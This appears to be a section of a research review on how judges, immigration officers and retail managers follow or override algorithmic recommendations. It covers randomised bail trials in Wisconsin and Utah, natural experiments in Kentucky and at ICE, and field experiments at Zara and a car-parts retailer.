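The most detailed published analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, covers 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year, around 40 per cent of all enrolled cases. It compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both groups, including the cases in which the judge never saw the recommendation.

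| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended, judge agreed | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge agreed | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge gave signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

With the printout, the judge did what the PSA recommended in 75.5 per cent of cases, but would have agreed with it in 69.9 per cent without seeing it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), or about one decision in 18, is the tool's influence in the sense used earlier (*A* − *B*). A court that recorded only the decisions made with the printout might report an override rate of about 25 per cent and wrongly conclude that the judge relied heavily on the tool.

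Much of the 69.9 per cent agreement could have arisen by chance. The judge gave signature bonds in about 75 per cent of these cases and the PSA recommended them in about 64 per cent. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 57 per cent of the time. Only about 13 points of the agreement therefore reflect similar assessments of the defendants.

The review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi says that judges who were shown the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time. In the counts above, 70 per cent is the rate of agreement in the group that was not shown it. The mistake is easy to make because the trial's paper mentions disagreement in "slightly more than 30%" of cases before it compares the groups. It matters because judges who had not seen the PSA could agree with it only by coincidence, so the figure does not measure compliance.

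With the printout, the judge followed 89 per cent of the recommendations for a signature bond and 52 per cent of those for cash bail. Without it, the figures were 85 and 43 per cent. The printout raised agreement more for cash bail, partly because agreement there was lower to begin with and had more room to rise.

The shifts also cancelled out, and the judge gave exactly 705 signature bonds in each group. Seeing the PSA made the judge a little harsher towards defendants it rated risky and a little more lenient towards the others, so the release rate alone would not have shown the tool's effect.

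Women received signature bonds in 79 per cent of cases without the PSA and 84 per cent with it. For men, the rates were 74 and 72 per cent. Imai and colleagues call this difference between the sexes suggestive, but with only 400 women in the data, chance could easily have produced it.

Three features of the design affect how to interpret the 5.6-point difference. Court staff withheld the whole printout, so the difference includes the effect of the summary of the defendant's record as well as the effect of the advice. The lawyers could see the PSA whenever the judge could, so part of the effect may have come through their arguments. The same judge also handled cases in both groups, and could have learned from the printouts what kind of defendant the PSA flags and applied that in the other hearings. This would raise agreement there and make the tool look less influential than it was. The researchers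 kept only each defendant's first arrest to limit spillovers between cases, but the judge could still learn from other defendants' printouts.

### Whether the decisions got better

The researchers considered two kinds of error. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then rearrested. Nobody can count the first kind directly because of the selective labels problem.

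Random assignment gets around the problem because the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. Each of these defendants gets either a signature bond, which is the right decision, or cash bail, which is an error (a false positive). If the judge correctly releases more of them when given the PSA, the judge must be wrongly imposing bail on correspondingly fewer. Researchers can count the correct releases, so they can calculate the difference in false positives between the groups without knowing how many there were in either.

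In the first year's figures on new arrests, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4 per cent) without the PSA got a signature bond and were not arrested again. With it, the figure was 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent), so false positives fell by 0.7 points. False negatives fell by 1.1 points, from 211 (22.4 per cent) to 202 (21.3 per cent). The judge's overall error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower with the PSA. The margin of error is about 7 points either way without adjusting for differences between defendants, so the true effect could be a moderate improvement or a moderate worsening.

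The published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which adjusts for defendants' characteristics and uses slightly updated data, likewise finds no significant change in either kind of error and describes its estimates as relatively precise. But the trial had little chance of finding an improvement in this first year of data, even if the PSA was fairly useful. The PSA changed about 5.6 decisions in every 100. If all of those changes had been corrections, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points, which is still inside the rough 7-point margin. If two-thirds had been corrections and one-third new mistakes, it would have fallen by less than 2 points.

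The same analysis found that the PSA acting alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly the better choice if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, neither was clearly better. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the PSA's inputs and asked to decide.

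In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail too readily by the researchers' measure. The judge corrected for that by giving signature bonds to about half of the defendants recommended for cash bail, which makes the low rate of agreement look more reasonable. However, the overrides were not especially skilful. When the researchers looked separately at cases with and without a cash bail recommendation, they found that the judge "does not necessarily override the PSA recommendations correctly".

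In the final results, which cover the full period, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that the hearing officers, whom the county calls commissioners, moved modestly towards the recommendations (*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). In their clearest example, defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new offences got a signature bond in 58 per cent of cases without the PSA and 45 per cent with it. Most of the difference went into bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19 to 30 per cent.

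The PSA made no significant difference to new offences, violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Defendants committed new offences in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without it. Griffin and colleagues think there were probably two reasons. The scores did not sort defendants well, as those with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself also seemed to have little effect, as they estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently because of it.

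The second reason alone would be enough to hide an effect. If the tool changes 56 decisions in 1,000 and 5 per cent of those defendants respond to bail, about three people in 1,000 behave differently, assuming every change was in the right direction. Even a trial several times as large would probably be too small to detect this. Researchers who judge a recommendation system by final outcomes can therefore find no effect even when it changes decisions, if those decisions make little difference to what happens next.

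### A second trial in Utah

The same research group ran a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, preprint) uses 9,855 first arrests from it. In Utah, the judge makes the first bail decision from a file, with no hearing and nobody arguing for either side. The file contains the charges, a police officer's account in a paragraph or two, any criminal record the judge chooses to look up, and the PSA for defendants in the group that had one. Defendants whose out-of-state records the software could not read were left out.

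The table compares the two trials. "Release" means release without cash bail. The Utah agreement rates come from combining percentages in the preprint.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% |
| Judges chose release, PSA not shown | 75% | 18% |
| Judges chose release, PSA shown | 74% | 24% |
| Agreement, PSA not shown | 70% | 42% |
| Agreement, PSA shown | 76% | 48% |
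| Rise in agreement | 5.6 points | 6 points |

The PSA recommended release for nearly the same share of defendants in Wisconsin and Utah. The override rate was 24 per cent in Wisconsin and 52 per cent in Utah, because Utah's judges were far more inclined to set bail. The tool raised agreement by about 6 points in both states, so the difference in override rates is not evidence that Wisconsin's judges trusted it more.

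The PSA's effect can also be measured by the share of disagreements it removed. The Dane County judge would have departed from the PSA in 30 per cent of cases without seeing it, and did so in 24.5 per cent after seeing it, so it removed roughly one disagreement in five. In Utah the figure was about one in ten. By this measure the Dane County judge was easier to persuade, but the difference is much smaller than the gap in override rates.

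The tool also made Utah judges more lenient, whereas it did not change the overall level of leniency in Dane County. When Utah judges saw a recommendation to release, they followed it 28 per cent of the time. When they did not see it, their decisions matched it 20 per cent of the time. They agreed with about 85 per cent of recommendations against release whether or not they saw them. The same scores can make a court more or less lenient, depending on how lenient its judges already are.

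The Utah data also give a rough idea of how useful the recommendation is. When judges had not seen the PSA, about 13 per cent of the people it would have recommended releasing had a new arrest within two years, compared with about 22 per cent of the others. So the tool does separate people by risk, but nearly four in five of those it would not have recommended releasing had no new arrest. Both figures probably understate the risk, because defendants whom judges kept in jail could not commit the offences that the trial counted.

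### Why judges depart from the recommendation

The simplest justification for an override is that the judge has information the score lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant who expresses remorse or has a gang tattoo, which a score based on criminal records doesn't include. If this were the main reason for overrides, judges should override more when they know more. But the Utah judges, who had only a file, overrode twice as often as the Dane County judge, who heard from lawyers and saw the defendant.

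When the PSA recommended release and Utah judges had not seen it, 9.8 per cent of the defendants they released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0 per cent of those given cash bail. Judges were apparently picking out people with somewhat higher risk, perhaps from the police account. But 86 per cent of those given cash bail were not arrested again, and Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons cannot show whether a decision was correct. Studies that use the random assignment of cases have gone further, and one finds that a minority of judges override well enough to beat the algorithm.

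Habit is a second explanation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges' bail decisions seemed to depend almost entirely on what the prosecutor asked for, although judges say they weigh many factors, including the charges, criminal history, employment and local ties. In a later experiment, a rule using only two factors best fitted the decisions of 75.5 per cent of the participants. A judge who already uses a shortcut like this in a two-minute hearing has to abandon it to follow a printed score.

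Judges also give great weight to the present charge. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that judges tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The PSA relies mostly on the past record, so if judges think this way, they will override it predictably, by releasing repeat offenders arrested for minor offences and setting bail for first offenders accused of serious ones.

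Fear of blame would explain why Utah's judges overrode mostly towards cash bail, but the Dane County judge had the same reason to be afraid and overrode mostly towards leniency. In Utah's PSA group, judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 46 per cent of all cases, and released against the recommendation in less than 6 per cent. The Dane County judge overrode towards leniency 162 times and towards cash bail 70 times. Blame may matter a good deal in some courts and not others, or Utah's judges may have treated bail as a temporary measure, since a later hearing could change it.

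*Judging Risk*, a study of sentencing rather than bail, finds that judges' use of risk assessment is "highly variable" and, from a survey, that their attitudes to it are divided. In Virginia, where a tool recommends which convicted people could avoid prison, Stevenson and Doleac later found that judges' departures from the advice were related to the person's age, marital status, employment and race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while black defendants received longer ones. Overrides can reflect a judge's prejudice as well as their knowledge.

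### How strong is the evidence against over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They found the studies they reviewed, mostly from the United States, through targeted searches, and they say that their review is not systematic and may reflect their choice of literature.

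The trials support the claim about modest effects well. The claim also agrees with an experiment in which laypeople changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, close to the 5.6 and 6 points in the two courts. The results of observational studies are less clear. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 such studies, which found that tools reduced incarceration with an odds ratio of 0.63, and calls the reduction small. If 40 per cent of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that ratio would lower the share to about 30 per cent, a reduction most courts would consider large. But more than half of the 22 studies were at serious risk of bias, so the randomised trials deserve more weight.

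Judges in these courts did not defer completely to the tool, since their rates of agreement with its recommendations were 76 and 48 per cent. The review also points to evidence that the tool's effect declined over the years in Virginia, as it did in Kentucky. The effect should have grown if judges were gradually handing their decisions over to the software.

These averages can still hide over-reliance in particular cases, because an agreement rate of 76 per cent doesn't show how often the judge followed the tool when it was wrong. The obvious place to look is among Dane County defendants with a score of 5, who were 13 percentage points less likely to get a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA. The scores there did not separate higher-risk from lower-risk defendants well, and cash bail deterred almost nobody, so some of these defendants probably had to find money for no benefit to anyone.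 Nobody asked the judge to explain, so we can't tell from the trial whether the judge trusted the score too much or only made a cautious choice within the law's limits.

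## Natural experiments on recommendations in bail, detention and sentencing

In the Wisconsin trial, the judge received the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's record on one printout, so the trial measured their combined effect. Two policy changes come closer to testing the recommendation alone. Kentucky added a recommendation to a risk score its judges already had, and the US immigration agency removed a recommendation its officers were used to seeing.

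### Adding a recommendation in Kentucky

Pretrial officers in Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points using 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's criminal record. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided on bail within minutes.

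From June 2011, officers had to report the risk level and, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, the recommendation against money bail. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. To follow the recommendation, judges would have had to become far more lenient. Albright finds that 90 per cent of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been waiving money bail in only 32 per cent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

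Her first design, a difference-in-differences comparison, compares low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones in more than 130,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. After the law, the rate of lenient bail (no money required) barely changed for high-risk defendants, but rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 per cent, for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

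The two groups moved in parallel before the law, but Albright has less than three months of data from that period because Kentucky changed its scoring formula in March 2011. With so little data, a diverging trend would be harder to spot.

The override rate alone understates the recommendation's influence. After the law, Kentucky's judges followed about 46 per cent of the recommendations and overrode about 54 per cent. Without the new policy, they would have been lenient in 31 per cent of such cases, so it raised that share by about 15 percentage points. The rise is more than twice as large as the increase in agreement in the Wisconsin and Utah trials, even though Kentucky's judges overrode more often than the Wisconsin judge did.

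### Separating the recommendation from the score

The second design uses only cases near the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is hardly less risky than one with 14, but after June 2011 the recommendation of leniency applied only to the first. Two other things change at that line. The judge hears "moderate" instead of "high", and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction jumps from about 40 to about 60 per cent.

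Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measures how much the gap in lenient bail across the line changed after June 2011. She does the same at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Gap in lenient bail across the line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
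| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges gave lenient bail to 16 per cent of defendants who scored 14 points, so a rise of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

The second row addresses the possibility that some judges may have started hearing the risk level and the recommendation at the same time, since officers did not have to mention risk levels before the law. The gap between low and moderate risk shows how strongly judges reacted to the label alone. Before the law, this gap was 7.9 points, 80 per cent of its later size, so Albright infers that judges had been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases.

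In the other 20 per cent, the "moderate" label was also new to the judge. If the label by itself raises lenient bail by *L* points at the upper line, the effect of the recommendation is:

6.2 − 0.2 × *L*

Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points and judges used the label in only 80 per cent of decisions, so *L* cannot exceed 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points. *L* would be smaller if the felony convictions explained part of the gap. The recommendation's effect therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the line.

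That range reflects only the uncertainty about the label. The calculation treats the four measured gaps as exact, although those from before the law rest on a few months of data and are much noisier than the others. The percentages also make the two designs' results look more alike than they are. The effect near the line is less than half the 15 percentage points that Albright found for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it looks similar as a percentage because judges were rarely lenient near the line to begin with.

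### Why Albright favours the blame explanation

Albright tests whether the recommendation mattered only as information by looking at defendants whose low risk was obvious without the label. These defendants had zero points and faced only misdemeanour charges, and they made up 7 per cent of cases. Lenient bail for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

This result makes it hard to attribute the whole change to new information. Albright prefers the blame model, but her direct evidence for it is anecdotal. She cites reports that, after attempts at bail reform in New York City, judges there routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

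Another possible explanation is that the new law required judges to give a reason for setting money bail but not for waiving it. The extra effort was tiny, but these calls lasted only a few minutes, and a small inconvenience may be enough to change the default response. This would also have made lenient bail more common for obviously low-risk defendants. One way to distinguish the explanations would be to test whether judges follow recommendations more closely when they have more to fear from the public.

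### Removing an option at the immigration agency

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests non-citizens whom the government may deport, and decides whether to detain them while their cases proceed. Since 2013 its officers have used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. Koulish and Evans (2020) describe how it works in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. An officer interviews the person, and the software adds information from government databases. The software rates flight risk and risk to public safety as low, medium or high, and a table converts the two ratings into a recommendation. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

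The tool originally had four possible outputs: detain, detain but allow release on bond, release, or leave the choice to a supervisor. ICE dropped the bond option in February 2015. On 5 June 2017 it also dropped the release option, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions just before and just after that date. The method, a regression discontinuity in time, relies on other influences changing gradually while the software changed overnight. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent of decisions. Officers followed "detain" recommendations at only a slightly lower rate than before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

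The update halved the number of people released but hardly changed the acceptance rate. The hypothetical figures below, for 1,000 people before and after the update, fit the pattern that Hausman reports.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 700, of whom 14 go free | 920, of whom 28 go free |
| Tool recommends release | 50, of whom 20 go free | None |
| Tool refers the case to a supervisor | 250, of whom 66 go free | 80, of whom 22 go free |
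| Total released | 100 | 50 |
| Acceptance of "detain" recommendations | 98% | 97% |
| Acceptance of all recommendations | 94% | 97% |

In this example, the acceptance rate for detention falls by one point, while the overall rate rises by three because ICE has removed the recommendations its officers most often rejected. A manager who monitored the tool by the overall rate would think that staff liked the update and that it had otherwise changed little.

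Officers could still override the tool, as an ICE spokesman pointed out in a news report quoted in the lawsuit *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. Hausman found that before the change they overrode well over half of the release recommendations but almost none of the detention recommendations. He suggests that this may reflect their lack of independence, since ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors.

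### What else changed at ICE

The June 2017 update removed the word "release" and made the software refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. ICE also changed how it scored flight risk. Hausman cannot separate the effects of these changes, so his estimate describes the whole update. Kentucky offers better evidence about the effect of recommendations alone, because the scores there stayed the same.

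Politics may also have contributed. Koulish and Evans analysed 33,413 New York-area cases and found that officers started to depart from the tool's advice in February 2017, the month after President Trump's inauguration and four months before the update. ICE may therefore have changed the software partly to match what its officers were already doing. However, a gradual shift would not produce a sudden drop on 5 June, so it does not undermine Hausman's main result.

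Release was already rare in New York by then. Officers detained 60 per cent of people in 2014, 92 per cent in 2015 and 94 per cent in 2016, according to figures that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained from ICE and submitted in its case against the agency (NYCLU 2020). The big jump came in the year that ICE dropped the bond option, so 2015 may look like a second experiment in removing a recommendation.

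This natural experiment is much messier. Outright releases fell from 1,025 to 116 that year even though the tool could still recommend them, so the loss of the bond option cannot be the only cause. Cases also fell from 3,920 to 1,926. ICE had new enforcement priorities, which changed the tool's scoring, and it may have been arresting different people.

Officers also influenced the software. Koulish and Evans report that ICE revised the tool's scoring in December 2013 to accommodate supervisors' disagreements with it. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, likewise concludes that the agency edited the algorithm to fit its policy preferences by adding, deleting and reweighting violations. Such revisions raise the acceptance rate without persuading officers to change their decisions. Retraining a company's software on its managers' past decisions should have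 the same effect.

Overrides had become rare by the fiscal years 2022 and 2023. According to HSToday, a news site that covers homeland security, the inspector general reported in June 2024 that ICE had released 11,754 of the 339,478 people recommended for detention in those years. The acceptance rate was therefore about 97 per cent.

The auditors sampled 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not adequately justified 190 of them (71 per cent). Officers have to give written reasons only when they disagree with the tool, so auditors can find fault with the reasons for an override but have none to examine when an officer accepts. This gives staff another motive to accept.

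The 97 per cent also leaves out people ICE never assessed, who made up 33 per cent of those it detained in fiscal year 2023. The Newark and New York offices completed all their assessments, while Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in Houston, which completed 31 per cent, said that each field office could "do things their way". Ignoring the tool is a more complete rejection than overriding it, but override rates don't count it.

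### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

The Kentucky and ICE records don't show whether the people who overrode the software were right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), examines this question for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

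Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity. The software recommended detention for defendants with the top score for new criminal activity, about 16 per cent of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. The report also contained facts that the software did not use, such as a description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. Judges generally decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

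The judges overrode 12 per cent of the release recommendations and 54 per cent of the detention recommendations, or 18 per cent overall. The two kinds of override almost cancelled out, because the software recommended release for about 84 per cent of defendants and the judges released 83 per cent. Comparing only the totals would have suggested near-perfect agreement.

These rates depend on an unusual definition of release. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released if they paid money bail and as detained if they could not, whereas Albright counts any money bail as the harsher decision. About 37 per cent of the released defendants in the city, or roughly three in ten of all defendants, had money bail, so the override rate would be higher under Albright's definition.

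### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may disagree with the software because she thinks it is too lenient or too strict in general, which is a matter of policy, or because she thinks it has ranked defendants in the wrong order, which is a matter of prediction. Angelova and colleagues want to measure only disagreements about prediction, so they hold the number of releases fixed.

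If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 13 of them miss court or are arrested again, the misconduct rate is about 16 per cent. The benchmark is the rate among the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 11 of those would have committed misconduct, the benchmark is about 14 per cent, and the judge's choices raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who was stricter than the software but ranked defendants in the same order would match the benchmark, because she would have released the same 80 people.

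The judge will have detained some of the 80 low-scoring defendants, which creates the selective labels problem. The researchers solve it with the court's rota, which assigns judges more or less by chance to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Defendants who come before a strict judge are therefore similar, on average, to those who come before a lenient one.

Few judges release every defendant below a given score, so the researchers extrapolate to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if one did. Suppose that among defendants below the cutoff, judges who release 90 per cent see misconduct in 12 per cent of those released, and judges who release 95 per cent see it in 12.5 per cent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives an estimate of 13 per cent for the whole group. The researchers repeat this at a range of score cutoffs to estimate how the software would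 have done at each judge's release rate.

### How the judges did

On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15 per cent) higher under the judges than under the software at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the software and 10 per cent did better. They also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random.

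The finding about random choice is the least certain. The researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9 per cent of those the judges actually released. Together, these figures imply a rate of only about 9 per cent among the detained defendants, which would mean the judges detained safer people than they released. That is possible, but the 14.7 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. At the upper end, about 21 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, which would mean the judges detained riskier people than they released. The estimate of 69 per cent has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to over 95 per cent.

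The comparison with the software is more precise, with a standard error of 0.5 on the 2.4-point difference, but it still depends on the extrapolation. Without the random assignment of judges, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the software. In a more cautious calculation, the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and put bounds on the remaining defendants. In this calculation, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse.

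Judges could also look unskilled if their priorities differed from the researchers' measure, for example if they accepted more missed court dates to prevent violent crime. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Differing priorities are also a less likely explanation because the city's law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

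### The judges who beat the software

Judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated with their results in the second half (0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise), so the differences between judges are not just luck.

The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others did, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Ranking judges by override rate would therefore not help a court identify the best ones, and ordering all judges to override less would also restrain the few whose overrides helped.

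Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so there was roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look statistically significant by luck.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the software didn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts the software had. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they gained something from the facts it lacked. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, so whatever they added beyond the recorded facts was mostly noise.

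In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when they explained how they set money bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct well, and set money bail more often. Under money bail, a dangerous defendant with savings may go free while a harmless one without savings stays in jail. A judge who considers finances can avoid some of these mistakes.

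### Elections and alarming cases

In the same study, hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence while on release made the weaker judges much more likely to override the recommendation and detain low-risk defendants. The earlier case gave them almost no information about those defendants, and misconduct rates did not detectably change.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

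This fits the blame model, because releasing someone the software recommended detaining is risky for a candidate. It also fits a simpler explanation, that judges become harsher before elections and would have detained more people with or without the software. The two explanations differ on release recommendations. Judges trying to avoid blame would also follow those more closely, while judges who were just getting tougher would override them more often.

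Under either explanation, judges accepted the detention recommendations more often before elections and less often afterward, while the software stayed the same. Measuring acceptance only in the weeks before a vote would have overestimated how much the judges trusted the tool.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia judges overrode 57 per cent of their sentencing tool's recommendations for diversion (a sentence other than prison) and 27 per cent of those against diversion, according to Stevenson and Doleac's study, as cited by Hausman.

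| Setting | Lenient recommendations overridden | Strict recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| City bail court, 2016–2020 | 12% | 54% |
| Kentucky bail, after June 2011 | About 54% | None issued |
| Virginia sentencing | 57% | 27% |
| ICE, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost none |

The differences have a lot to do with where the designers set the threshold for recommending leniency. The city's software recommended release about as often as its judges were inclined to grant it. Kentucky's legislature recommended lenient bail for nearly three times as many people as had been getting it, and judges overrode more than half of those recommendations.

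Overrides are also harder to judge in sentencing than in bail. A bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a decision that raises misconduct is a mistake. Angelova and colleagues point out that the law allows sentencing judges to pursue several aims at once, while risk tools often predict only some of them. A tool that predicts reoffending will usually count youth against a defendant, because young people are arrested more often. A judge may override the tool because they see youth as a reason for mercy, which is not a prediction error.

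Virginia's judges could likewise defend their more lenient sentences for people with jobs, at least in part, by citing their views on punishment or rehabilitation, but their longer sentences for black defendants are much harder to defend that way.

An older study cited by Albright, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), shows that sentencing recommendations can influence judges even when they are wrong. Sentencing guidelines recommend a sentence based on the facts of the case, but officials sometimes miscalculated, so similar defendants received different recommendations. These mistakes moved sentences both up and down. Because a miscalculation contains no information about the defendant, judges who followed the guidelines only because they were informative, and who had checked them, would have ignored the errors.

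### Whether the effect lasts

The effects in Virginia and Kentucky both faded over the years. Albright's data end in June 2013, so her estimates cover only the law's first two years. Using them to judge the long run would overstate the recommendation's effect.

In July 2013, Kentucky replaced its tool with the Public Safety Assessment, which the Wisconsin and Utah judges also used. By 2016, Kentucky judges were responding to different scores, and perhaps to a different mix of recommendations, so the fall in releases doesn't prove that they had become less willing to follow the original tool's advice.

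ICE staff, by contrast, were still following about 97 per cent of detention recommendations five years after the update. An ICE supervisor reviews every officer's decision, and officers who release someone have to justify it. Kentucky's judges had no supervisor and could dismiss a recommendation in two words. This difference may explain why compliance lasted at ICE and weakened in the courts. However, ICE officers had rarely objected to detention even before the update, and they would have detained some of the same people without any software.

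## Field data on managers and advisers who receive recommendations

Judges and immigration officers rarely find out whether an override led to a worse result, but a company can check its sales. Two retailers also ignored their managers' overrides in randomly chosen cases and compared the profits. Nearly all the evidence from businesses concerns software that produces a price, a score or a list instead of written advice. Even the newest publications use older data; the 2025 study of college advising, for example, covers meetings held between 2016 and 2020.

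### Old habits at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) provides the most detailed record of how managers respond to price advice. It follows clearance sales at the Spanish fashion retailer Zara from 2010 to 2013. One manager per country sets new prices each week of a sale that lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Managers used to cut the price of a category if, at its current pace, it would not sell out by the end of the sale. They also liked to merge price categories, which left them with fewer decisions.

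Zara then introduced software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue, even if some stock goes unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily. In the winter 2010 sale, managers set the recommended price in 61.0 per cent of decisions in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 per cent in countries run by franchise companies.

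Most of the departures were price cuts. At least half of the recommendations were to leave the price alone, but the managers' median decision was a cut of about 20 per cent. Unlike doctors who click past drug alerts, these managers did something the software had advised against. They seem to have kept using their old rule. The probability that a manager departed from the recommendation rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the category would need to sell out. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a 2022 seminar abstract, describes similar behaviour by store managers, who put off orders when the software recommended ordering and rushed to order when it did not.

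The Zara data give mixed evidence on the earlier inference that overloaded people approve more of the plans put in front of them. When a product group had one more price category to decide on, franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to depart from the advice, which is weak evidence for the inference. Managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 points more likely to depart from it. These managers worked side by side at headquarters, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest they may have felt a need to prove themselves. That explanation resembles the reputation model, in which people override to look skilled.

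Zara tried to raise adherence by changing what managers saw on the screen. In summer 2011 it began showing them the revenue measure that the software maximises, but this made no significant difference to adherence. In summer 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 points relative to own-store managers' adherence. The researchers think the revenue figure meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

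The own-store managers saw the same changes at the same time, so they are an imperfect comparison group. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since managers with unusually low or high adherence in one sale tend to be closer to the average in the next.

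Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not tell how often managers who set the recommended price had already planned to. Revenue improved as adherence rose, but Zara made the changes in every country, so there was no comparison group to show whether higher adherence caused the improvement.

### Ignoring the overrides at random

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, measured the effect of overrides at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products that sold badly so that stores could remove them. Its buyers could reject the suggestion and keep the product, and they did so 71.24 per cent of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet.

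George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports on a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. The company used its buyers' overrides of software recommendations in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Stores that used the overrides earned 5.77 per cent less profit than stores that followed the software.

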